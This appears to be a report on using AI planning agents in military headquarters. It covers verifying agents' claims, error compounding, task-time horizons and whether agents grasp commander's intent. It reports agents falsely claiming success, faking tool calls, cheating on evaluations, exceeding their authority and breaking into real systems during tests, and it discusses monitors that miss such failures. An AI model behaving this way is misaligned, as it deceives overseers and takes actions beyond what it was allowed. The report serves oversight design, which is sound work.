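| The agent's report | The agent wrote a sentence | The agent may have sent nothing |
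| "Accepted" from the outgoing queue | The software has stored the message | It may never leave |
| Receipt from the battalion's computer | The message arrived | Nobody may have read it |
| Acknowledgement from a named officer | Somebody accepted the change | The officer may have misread it |
| The battalion's system returns the boundary it now uses | Its map matches the brigade's | Its companies may still have the old one |

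The last signal works like the readback in aviation, where a pilot repeats an altitude so the controller can catch mistakes. An ordinary program can compare the two sets of coordinates. It should also check the order number, so that an acknowledgement of yesterday's boundary doesn't count for today's.

The brigade also needs a safe rule to follow until the confirmation arrives. It could treat the wood as belonging to neither battalion, so that 1st Battalion stays out and the brigade approves any fire into it. The failed link would then delay the brigade somewhat, but its own troops would not be under artillery fire. An agent could still help by noticing that 2nd Battalion had not replied after ten minutes and asking a person to call by another radio.

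The confirmation must reach the staff without passing through the agent. If the agent reads the acknowledgement and summarises it, the staff are relying on its report again. Approvals must also bypass the agent, as the invented quotation shows. A commander's approval should come from the commander's own account, and the software that carries out the action should check it there.

The log should also be kept by software that the agent cannot alter, because agents can fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a hacking incident by OpenAI's agents in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked calls.

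Advani's study offers weak evidence that outside confirmation may reduce false claims of success. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, such claims made up between 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, they made up 3% of failures. The telecom tasks differed in other ways, and Advani does not claim that the customer's checks caused the difference.

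Having a second model read an agent's transcript is a weaker check. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had succeeded. When staff could review only the most suspicious tenth of cases, the best of the five found 13% of the failures that agents had reported as successes, because a confident closing message misled it too. A much simpler program, trained on word patterns from labelled examples, found 72%, although half its flags were false alarms.

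OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to write a separate report, called a confession, on any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Confessions could help staff decide which tasks to check first. But staff have no more reason to accept a confession without checking than to accept the original report, because both are the agent's own account.

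### Where no confirmation exists

A unit under radio silence can receive an order but can't acknowledge it, because transmitting would reveal its position. The staff can only record when they sent the message and plan for the possibility that the unit didn't receive it. Jamming also prevents acknowledgement. In both cases, an agent that reports "sent, no acknowledgement possible" is more useful than one that reports success.

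The staff get no acknowledgement from a target either, so after a strike they usually depend on video, a later photograph or intercepted conversations. In Kosovo, the resulting counts differed widely. An agent that merges pilots' reports into one total could make that total look more reliable than any of the reports. It would do better to list separately the vehicles photographed as wrecks, those that a pilot reported hitting and those that more than one pilot may have counted.

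An agent sometimes reports on its own reasoning, for example by writing that it considered three alternatives or weighed all the evidence. No outside system can confirm such a claim. A program can check a log of the documents the agent opened and reject a claim to have read 40 reports if the agent opened only 31, but the log can't show whether the agent gave any weight to what it read. To check that, an analyst has to take a few of the documents that should have mattered and see whether the conclusion fits them.

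## How small errors add up over a long planning task

A single error, such as an invented cargo, a stale record or a false report, can do harm. Planning takes an agent through a long series of steps, most of which use the results of earlier ones. Because each step can fail or spoil later ones, a task is less likely to succeed the more steps it needs, an effect called error compounding.

### The basic formula

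Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the plan. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ.

The US Army's planning process has seven steps. If each step had 20 sub-steps, such as measuring a road or looking up a unit's fuel, and an agent got each of the 140 sub-steps right 99% of the time, the chance of an error-free plan would be 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%. Checks that caught and corrected nine errors in ten would cut the error rate from one sub-step in 100 to one in 1,000, raising the chance of an error-free plan to 0.999¹⁴⁰, or about 87%. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements from a headquarters.

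Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Chance of 140 steps without an error | Steps at which that chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.08% | 14 |
| 99% | 24% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 87% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 98.6% | 6,931 |

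Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but lets it complete tasks about ten times longer. Tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slow while agents are quickly becoming able to do much longer ones.

### What the formula leaves out

Many errors are harmless. If an agent gives the length of a road as 41 km instead of 40, the plan will probably still work. If half of all errors don't matter, the 24% in the example rises to 50%, and if the agent also corrects half of the rest, the figure rises to 70%.

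An agent needs feedback to recover from an error. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but it gets no such message after wrongly guessing which road the enemy will take, at least until the fighting starts. Early errors in long-range planning therefore compound over every later step, as Reid and colleagues warn.

Errors also tend to cluster, so the formula can underestimate how many plans are error-free. Suppose one plan in ten uses a bad map, and the agent gets a tenth of its sub-steps wrong in those plans but none in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the plans contain no errors, compared with the 24% given by the formula.

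Clustered errors make checks less effective, though, if the checker relies on the same wrong information as the agent. Suppose a fifth of the agent's errors come from a mistaken belief that the checker shares. If the checks catch none of these but still catch nine in ten of the others, the chance of a plan without errors falls from 87% to about 68%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so one mistake could make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

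The researchers first had the models answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Its per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on, which the formula assumes won't happen.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if the history was correct, but they too got worse if it contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

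Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for being right rather than for continuing the text, and because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Telling a model without reasoning to check its own answers only partly fixed the problem.

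Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed beyond six. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. If planning were as easy as adding, a 140-step plan would then be free of errors more than 98% of the time.

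Correct reasoning in later steps doesn't remove an earlier error. If a model's running total is ten too high at turn 5 and the model adds every later number correctly, the total will still be ten too high at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues count those later turns as correct because they measure whether the model updated the total properly, not whether the total was right. A planning agent that starts from a wrong fact can likewise reason correctly at every step and still produce a flawed plan.

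### Time horizons

Researchers rarely know how many steps a real task contains, so they measure its length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

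METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, translating 140 intercepted messages is a short task done 140 times, because an error in one translation leaves the others intact. Writing a campaign plan is a long task because its parts depend on one another, so an error in one can affect the rest.

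Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's data. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, whether it is near the start of the task or near the end. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The agent's success rate then halves with each additional horizon, h, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life:

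chance of success = 0.5^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task. This is the pⁿ formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Solving it for an 80% chance of success gives t = 0.32h, and for a 99% chance t = 0.015h. An agent that succeeds half the time on a 40-hour task would thus reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard. In a February 2026 post, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

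chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, the agent is more likely to fail early in a task than late. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every language model, usually about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 | Both, for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | h | 40 hours in both |
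| 80% | 0.32h | 0.15h | 13 hours; 6 hours |
| 90% | 0.15h | 0.04h | 6 hours; 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.015h | 0.0009h | 35 minutes; 2 minutes |

The newer model is more favourable for very long tasks. On a task four times as long as the horizon, it gives a success rate of 20%, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it is less favourable for a commander who needs a success rate close to 99%. Ord also warns that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as his. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

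Success rates also differ between tasks of similar length by more than chance can explain. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result on all six attempts. Much of what looks like a steady risk of failure may therefore come from a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

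*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as a count of steps at which the agent could fail. The two explanations fit METR's data about equally well. If long tasks fail because small risks accumulate, checks along the way should help a staff a lot. If they fail because the whole problem is too hard for the agent, checks will show that it has failed but won't get the plan written.

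### How far the newest figures apply to planning

Measured horizons have grown so quickly that METR ran short of long tasks. In an evaluation published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder pointed out that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. In June, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

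METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are presumably 50% horizons, the kind METR usually quotes.

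The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one mistake in its own analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

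METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. If they also double every 3.6 months, the gap in the table between 2 minutes and 35 minutes equals about 15 months of progress. A headquarters that finds agents too unreliable for a task today should test them again soon.

However, the same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

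Horizons for software tasks also probably don't apply to staff work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

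Figures from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help. They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees.

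*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such workplace data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on real research work, by Naam's numbers. Part of the gap could come from real tasks that nobody could have finished, and the extrapolated horizons aren't METR's own measurements. But 12 minutes is so much shorter than a working week that a staff shouldn't use the software figure to decide how long an agent can plan unsupervised.

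### Several agents on one plan

A headquarters may give each part of a plan to a different agent, for example one for intelligence, one for supply and one for routes. This keeps each agent's task short but adds handovers, where information can get lost.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of failed tasks from several popular systems. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of the result. In one case, an agent knew that a login required a phone number but did not tell the agent trying to log in, and that agent did not ask. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a staff can still use the list to decide what to test.

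Adding agents as reviewers works best if they make different mistakes. A majority vote among three agents that are each right 90% of the time is right 97% of the time only if their errors are independent. If half of each agent's errors are shared by all three, the vote is right about 94% of the time. Agents that use the same model or read the same file will probably share many of their errors.

Errors can also spread between agents that work together, because they share facts. If the route-planning agent relies on a road that no longer exists, the supply agent will plan its fuel deliveries along it. A staff that multiplied the two agents' separate error rates would badly underestimate the chance that both fail at once.

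### A bridge with the wrong load limit

In a hypothetical case, an armoured brigade has two days to plan an attack on a town across a river. Its tanks weigh 65 tonnes each. The direct road would get them to the town by dawn, but it crosses a bridge with a load limit of 50 tonnes. The planning agent can't find that limit, so it uses the 70-tonne limit of another bridge on the same road.

| Planning step | What happens | Why the error survives |
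|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The agent writes that the bridge is "assumed to carry 70 tonnes" | The figure is plausible, and the sentence is one of hundreds |
| Course-of-action development | The agent keeps three drafts that use the bridge and drops a slower one that uses a floating bridge | The draft that did not depend on the limit is gone |
| War game | A simulation sends the tanks across in 40 minutes under enemy fire | The limit is an input, so no enemy move can contradict it |
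| Comparison | The staff score the drafts for speed and losses | All three contain the same error, so it doesn't affect their ranking |
| Approval | The commander sees a timeline with the tanks across by 04:00 | The timeline doesn't mention the limit |
| Orders production | The order gives each company a crossing time, and the floating bridge goes to another brigade | The word "assumed" has disappeared |

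At 03:00 the first tanks reach the river, and an engineer reads the true limit on a sign. The floating bridge is now hours away. The town's defenders, who heard the tanks coming, have until the afternoon to prepare.

The agent made one mistake and then did everything else correctly. A war game, a comparison and a timetable all indicated that the tanks could cross, but none of them was evidence about the bridge, because each took the 70-tonne limit from the step before. The results would have been the same if the real limit had been 20 tonnes. A more capable model would have calculated the crossing times more precisely from the same wrong number. A second agent that compared the order with the mission analysis would have found them consistent.

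Human staffs have also planned from bad numbers. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon measured progress partly by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and careful analysis in Washington could not correct the false figures. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

### Where a check does most good

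The brigade can fix an error much more easily if a check catches it early, though the timing makes no difference in the pⁿ formula. Just after mission analysis, the load limit appears in a single sentence that still contains the word "assumed". An engineer could settle it with a phone call or a photograph, and the agent would only have to change one line. After the war game, the staff would have to redo three drafts and the simulation. After the order, they would also have to recall equipment and correct what they had told the companies.

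The best place for the first checkpoint is therefore at the end of mission analysis, before the agent drafts any courses of action. People can't check everything then, but they don't need to. Suppose only ten of the 140 sub-steps produce facts that could ruin the plan. If each sub-step is 99% accurate, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. If people check those ten and catch nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 99%.

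The staff first have to find out which ten facts matter, and an agent can help by changing one assumption at a time and running the war game again. If the plan still works with a bridge limit of 50 tonnes, nobody needs to call the engineer, but if it fails, the limit goes to the top of the list of facts to check. This method tests only the assumptions that the agent has written down, so a person who knows the ground should also look for missing ones.

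Late checks are still necessary because an agent can introduce new errors while it writes the order. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which a person must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. In the bridge case, the commander would give that approval on seeing the timeline, and by then would not notice the assumption unless something on the page pointed to it. The design partly solves this by requiring each recommendation to include its supporting evidence. The paper also recommends that testers report how performance changes with task length, which would show a staff how much planning an agent can do between checkpoints.

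The brigade needs one more check before it gives away the floating bridge, because that decision is hard to reverse. By then somebody should have looked at the actual bridge, using a reconnaissance team or a drone with a camera good enough to read the sign.

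## Whether agents understand what a commander intends

A planning agent can have every fact right and still produce a plan the commander doesn't want. Military orders deliberately leave out much of what subordinates need to know, and subordinates have to infer it from the operation's purpose. An agent that misunderstands that purpose can do harm even if it follows its instructions exactly.

### Why orders are incomplete

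The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) starts from the view that war is chaotic, that no plan can allow for everything, and that junior leaders on the spot often know more about the battle than headquarters does. Under mission command, commanders therefore tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. They put the operation's purpose and desired end state in a short paragraph called the commander's intent. According to the manual, commanders should write it themselves, deliver it in person if they can, and keep it simple enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

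Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, and then act on their own to achieve the commander's intent. The manual calls this disciplined initiative and makes it a duty. Before departing from orders, subordinates ask whether the action would further the intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units. They contact the commander first if there is time, but act anyway if there isn't or if they can't get through.

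In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They had been sent to protect an amphibious landing. Without waiting for new orders, small groups cut communications lines and attacked any enemy forces they met. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

Soldiers can fill gaps in this way because they have learned the same doctrine, trained together and found out what their commander cares about. An agent's model has probably learned a good deal of published doctrine, but it took part in none of the exercises, and its only information about the commander is what the harness supplies. Commanders also give more freedom to people whose judgement has proved sound, but an agent's record starts again whenever the headquarters replaces its model.

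In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) list which principles of mission command a machine could meet. The ratings are "Yes" for competence and accepting risk, "No" for mutual trust, and "Yes and No" for commander's intent, which depends on the context. They come from a 2020 source, which predates today's language models. The "No" for trust is probably the least outdated, because it concerns shared experience rather than skill.

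Armies don't always give subordinates this much freedom. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) describes a spectrum from mission command to detailed orders that allow little discretion. Detailed orders suit situations where a miscalculation could be calamitous. They also usually suit offensive cyber operations. Before the battle of Hamel in 1918, General John Monash let his subordinates change his plan of attack, but once the fighting began he insisted that everyone keep to it. A headquarters could similarly give agents wide freedom while they draft and very little once they can send orders.

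### The Charge of the Light Brigade

People misread orders too. On 25 October 1854, at Balaclava in the Crimean War, the British commander, Lord Raglan, saw from high ground that Russian troops were preparing to remove captured British guns from a nearby ridge. He sent Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, a written order to advance rapidly and try to prevent the enemy from carrying away the guns.

Lucan was down in the valley and couldn't see those guns. He asked the messenger, Captain Nolan, which ones Raglan meant. Nolan gestured, and Lucan took him to mean the Russian artillery at the far end of the valley. Lucan sent the Light Brigade towards it, and the brigade came under fire from three sides. About 670 men took part and roughly 110 died.

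Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame. Raglan's order stated its purpose, but only someone standing where he stood could tell which guns he meant. An earlier order had told the cavalry to recover the heights, and Raglan expected Lucan to read the two together. Lucan asked the messenger for clarification, but the messenger could not or would not give it. To ask Raglan, Lucan would have had to send a rider back up the hill, and the order ended with the word "Immediate". Like Lucan, an agent often has the words of an order but lacks the information that made them clear to the person who wrote them.

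Mission command is hard to practise even in peacetime. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". In work discussed by the Australian Army Research Centre, the historian David Stahel argues that even the German armies that invented mission command applied it unevenly. A fair test of an agent would therefore compare its response to an incomplete order with what real officers do.

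### One order, four mistakes

Suppose an agent on a brigade's staff receives the order "Seize the bridge so that the brigade can cross by 0600". At 0100 a drone photograph shows that the enemy has destroyed the bridge. The task is now impossible, but its purpose, getting the brigade across, may still be achievable. Although the order doesn't mention it, the brigade is crossing to relieve a surrounded battalion.

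| Mistake | What the agent does | What a good staff officer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the letter against the purpose | Plans an attack on the ruins and reports the site seized at 0430, with the brigade stuck on the near bank | Look for another way across |
| Fills a gap with an unstated assumption | Finds a ford and times the first vehicle to enter the water at 0600, when the commander wanted the last one across by then | Ask, or write the assumption at the top of the plan |
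| Exceeds its authority | Orders a neighbouring brigade's engineers to bring their floating bridge | Ask the division, which commands both brigades |
| Misses a change of purpose | Sends the brigade over the ford at 0500, although the surrounded battalion broke out at 0300 | Ask whether the brigade should still cross |

Correcting one of these mistakes can cause another, because an agent that follows its instructions more strictly is more likely to attack the ruins, while one with more discretion is more likely to take the engineers.

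The change of purpose is the hardest to notice because the reason for crossing appears only in the division's order, and news of the breakout arrives as a routine status report. This is one reason that, under US doctrine, subordinates should know the intent of commanders two levels up.

Even a good new plan may need approval. The US manual lists river crossings among the operations that need tighter central control, because many units have to move in sequence. The agent's best response at 0100 would be to report that the bridge is down, propose the ford and the floating bridge, and name the officer who would have to approve each.

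### Whether agents ask

Researchers have tested how models handle unstated assumptions by giving them incomplete instructions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models often settled on one reading of an incomplete question and gave a confident wrong answer. When prompted to ask for clarification, they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

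The three researchers propose training models with two rewards. One is positive or negative depending on whether the query really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

A separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. A reply that raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 80% produces a gain of about 1.4, and one that leaves that chance unchanged produces a gain of zero. This training needs a known right answer, which an army would have only for exercises in which somebody had recorded what the commander wanted.

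*LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions and let them question a simulated user. An automated judge then looked for faults in the questions. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, rising to 48% when they failed the task. Harder tasks may have caused both the poor questions and the failures. Still, agents that asked questions did worse than they did with full instructions, even though the user would clarify anything in the original request.

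Asking more isn't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 incomplete software tasks, found that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and that irrelevant replies clutter the model's input. In a headquarters, the person who has to reply may be the commander. An agent should ask only if

chance its reading is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong reading > cost of asking.

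Suppose asking a question takes ten minutes and acting on a wrong reading would waste six hours. If the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong, continuing without asking loses 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 2%, the average loss is about seven minutes, so it should write down its assumption and continue. But this calculation depends on a good estimate of the chance of error, and the agents in the Princeton tests were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

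A military test could copy the design of *AM-Bench* (2026), which runs each of 48 computer tasks with different information withheld so that testers can see which gap causes a failure. The request may have several readings, a necessary input may be missing, or the user may have left out a restriction. The bridge order has all three gaps: "cross by 0600" has two readings, the order names no ford, and it doesn't specify whose engineers the agent may use.

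### Goals that change partway

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a user's goal changes during a task. Its 315 customer-service tasks cover banking, retail and air travel, and more than half are built on templates from an earlier benchmark. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, for example asking about recent transactions and then disputing one. An agent counts as having recovered from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human. The task score combines correct actions (45%), compliance with the rules (30%) and information given to the customer (25%).

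| Model | Airline: changes recovered | Airline: task score | Retail: changes recovered | Retail: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 51.3% |

An agent can acknowledge a new goal and still fail to achieve it. GPT-4o recovered from more goal changes than Claude in the airline tasks but had a lower task score. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns.

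These models are now old, and the test was easier than the bridge case in one respect, because the customers often announced the change, while nobody tells the brigade's agent that its purpose no longer applies. *AgentChangeBench* also counts a transfer to a human as a failure to recover, but in a headquarters that may be the agent's best option.

### Tests on military tasks

The closest military tests check whether models keep to rules, which is only part of understanding intent. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations to 21 commercial models, and found critical gaps. A model has to know the limits on force to stay within them reliably, but even if it knows them all, it could still miss the commander's intent, for example by attacking a bridge that is already in ruins.

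*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tests something closer to an operational order. It gave four small models ten plain-language commands for controlling battlefield devices. The smallest, Gemma-2B, passed all ten under both lenient and strict scoring. Some of the larger models did what the user asked but exceeded their authority by breaking a policy limit. The lenient scoring could still pass such a result if it met the overall aim. Ten commands are also very few, since a model that succeeds only 74% of the time would pass all ten about one time in 20.

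Neither test compares models with officers. In a direct comparison, models and officers would receive the same bridge order, photograph and status report about the battalion. The commander who wrote the order could then judge the plans without knowing who or what had produced them.

### Whether agents displace human judgement

Better scores on such a test would not satisfy Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, because a human would still not be doing the interpreting. Davidovic argues that the choice of target depends largely on how somebody has combined and interpreted the intelligence. An agent that does this work chooses which sensor to use next, which of two conflicting reports to believe and when to consult a person. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it reworks the intent itself.

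International proposals for governing military AI require human judgement over the use of force. Davidovic holds that this judgement counts only if it helps explain why a target was struck. If the police withhold an alibi and a prosecutor charges an innocent person, the police's omission mainly explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it. Davidovic concludes that an officer who approves a strike is "window-dressing" if an agent selects the evidence for it.

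The claim about intelligence is well supported. The planners in the Chinese ship case and the officers behind the Minab strike relied on information that other people had prepared. Davidovic concedes that it was unclear how much of this work militaries had given to agents, but the Pentagon has since launched Agent Network to do much of it.

Davidovic is less convincing in arguing that a language model would have to interpret even an explicit rule about when to consult a person. The harness can hold every outgoing order until an officer approves it, whatever the model outputs, and the paper itself recommends building in parts that no model interprets. But the objection still applies to the selection of evidence, because the harness can't determine which reports the agent should have shown the officer.

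The standard of explanation may also be too strict, because human staffs select evidence and interpret intent every day, and mission command deliberately gives subordinates initiative. Davidovic could reply that a commander can question a staff officer and hold that officer responsible. The argument would then be about who is responsible for an interpretation. US doctrine already holds commanders responsible for whatever they delegate, but assigning responsibility this way doesn't help them judge well.

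How much human judgement remains depends mostly on how many targets people have to review. If an analyst reads the decisive evidence for one planned strike, the analyst's judgement helps explain the outcome, but staff can't read the evidence for every target when software suggests 1,000 in a day. Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic and instead proposes better testing and limits on how far removed human judgement can be from the outcome.

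### The case for plain-language orders

Davidovic also explains why commanders might want these agents. Older command software could raise an alert when something crossed a perimeter or a battery ran low, but only if programmers had anticipated the event. In the middle of an operation, a commander can tell a language model that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the model can search all the available sensor data for clues. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

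A conventional route planner would report that there is no route over a destroyed bridge. It cannot use the words after "so that" in the bridge order, but a language model can use them to look for a ford.

Nichols argues that agents are subordinates that can receive intent. He commands dozens of them in his basement, where they look for underpriced computer hardware and keep working when he is unreachable. But this is a hobby with an easily stated purpose, and mistakes presumably cost only money. Nichols also points out that agents' abilities are uneven. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander therefore can't assume that an agent that handled a hard order well will understand an easy one.

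Language models are probably the better choice for orders that nobody could have programmed software to handle in advance, but their mistakes are harder to notice. A language model that misreads an order may still give the staff a complete and well-written plan, whereas a route planner that fails gives them no route.

### What developers tell models to do

Developers have to decide how far a model should look beyond the words of an instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, has had faithfulness to human intent as its foundation since October 2026. Under the spec, instructions are normally the clearest evidence of what people want, and the model should use judgement in situations they don't cover. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather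 than work around the rules.

In the bridge case, the two documents would often lead a model to the same action. Both seem to allow it to propose a ford in the brigade's own area, because no rule forbids it. The difference would matter if the only way across were the neighbouring brigade's floating bridge and nobody were available to approve its use. Microsoft's draft would then require the model to stop and report failure. OpenAI's document also sets firm limits and requires human oversight, but it appears to leave more to the model's judgement.

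US doctrine requires a human officer in the same position to act within the commander's intent. That duty assumes the officer has years of training and the commander's trust, so an army has good reason not to extend it to an agent that loses contact with headquarters. For most military uses, Microsoft's rule is the safer default, provided the agent reports the failure immediately.

Neither document shows how a model will behave. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Agents from several developers have broken into real systems during tests, in some cases after mistaking those systems for a simulation.

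### Briefing the plan back

Armies already have a way to check whether a subordinate has understood. Australian doctrine requires subordinate commanders to explain their understanding back to the commander, clearly and regularly. Otherwise the commander may give directions based on a false picture of the battle the subordinate is fighting.

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant told General Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army, left the method to him and asked for his plan. Sherman sent one within a week and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against other Union forces. This was better evidence of understanding than repeating the order would have been, because it showed that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into Grant's.

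A language model can paraphrase almost any order, so a commander should ask for more than a summary. Before acting, the agent should state the purpose, its assumptions, the units it intends to use and where the brigade will be at 0600. An agent that plans to attack the ruins would then have to report that the brigade will still be on the near bank. The commander could also ask how the plan would change if the ford were too deep. If Lucan had been able to tell Raglan which guns he was about to charge, Raglan would have seen the mistake.

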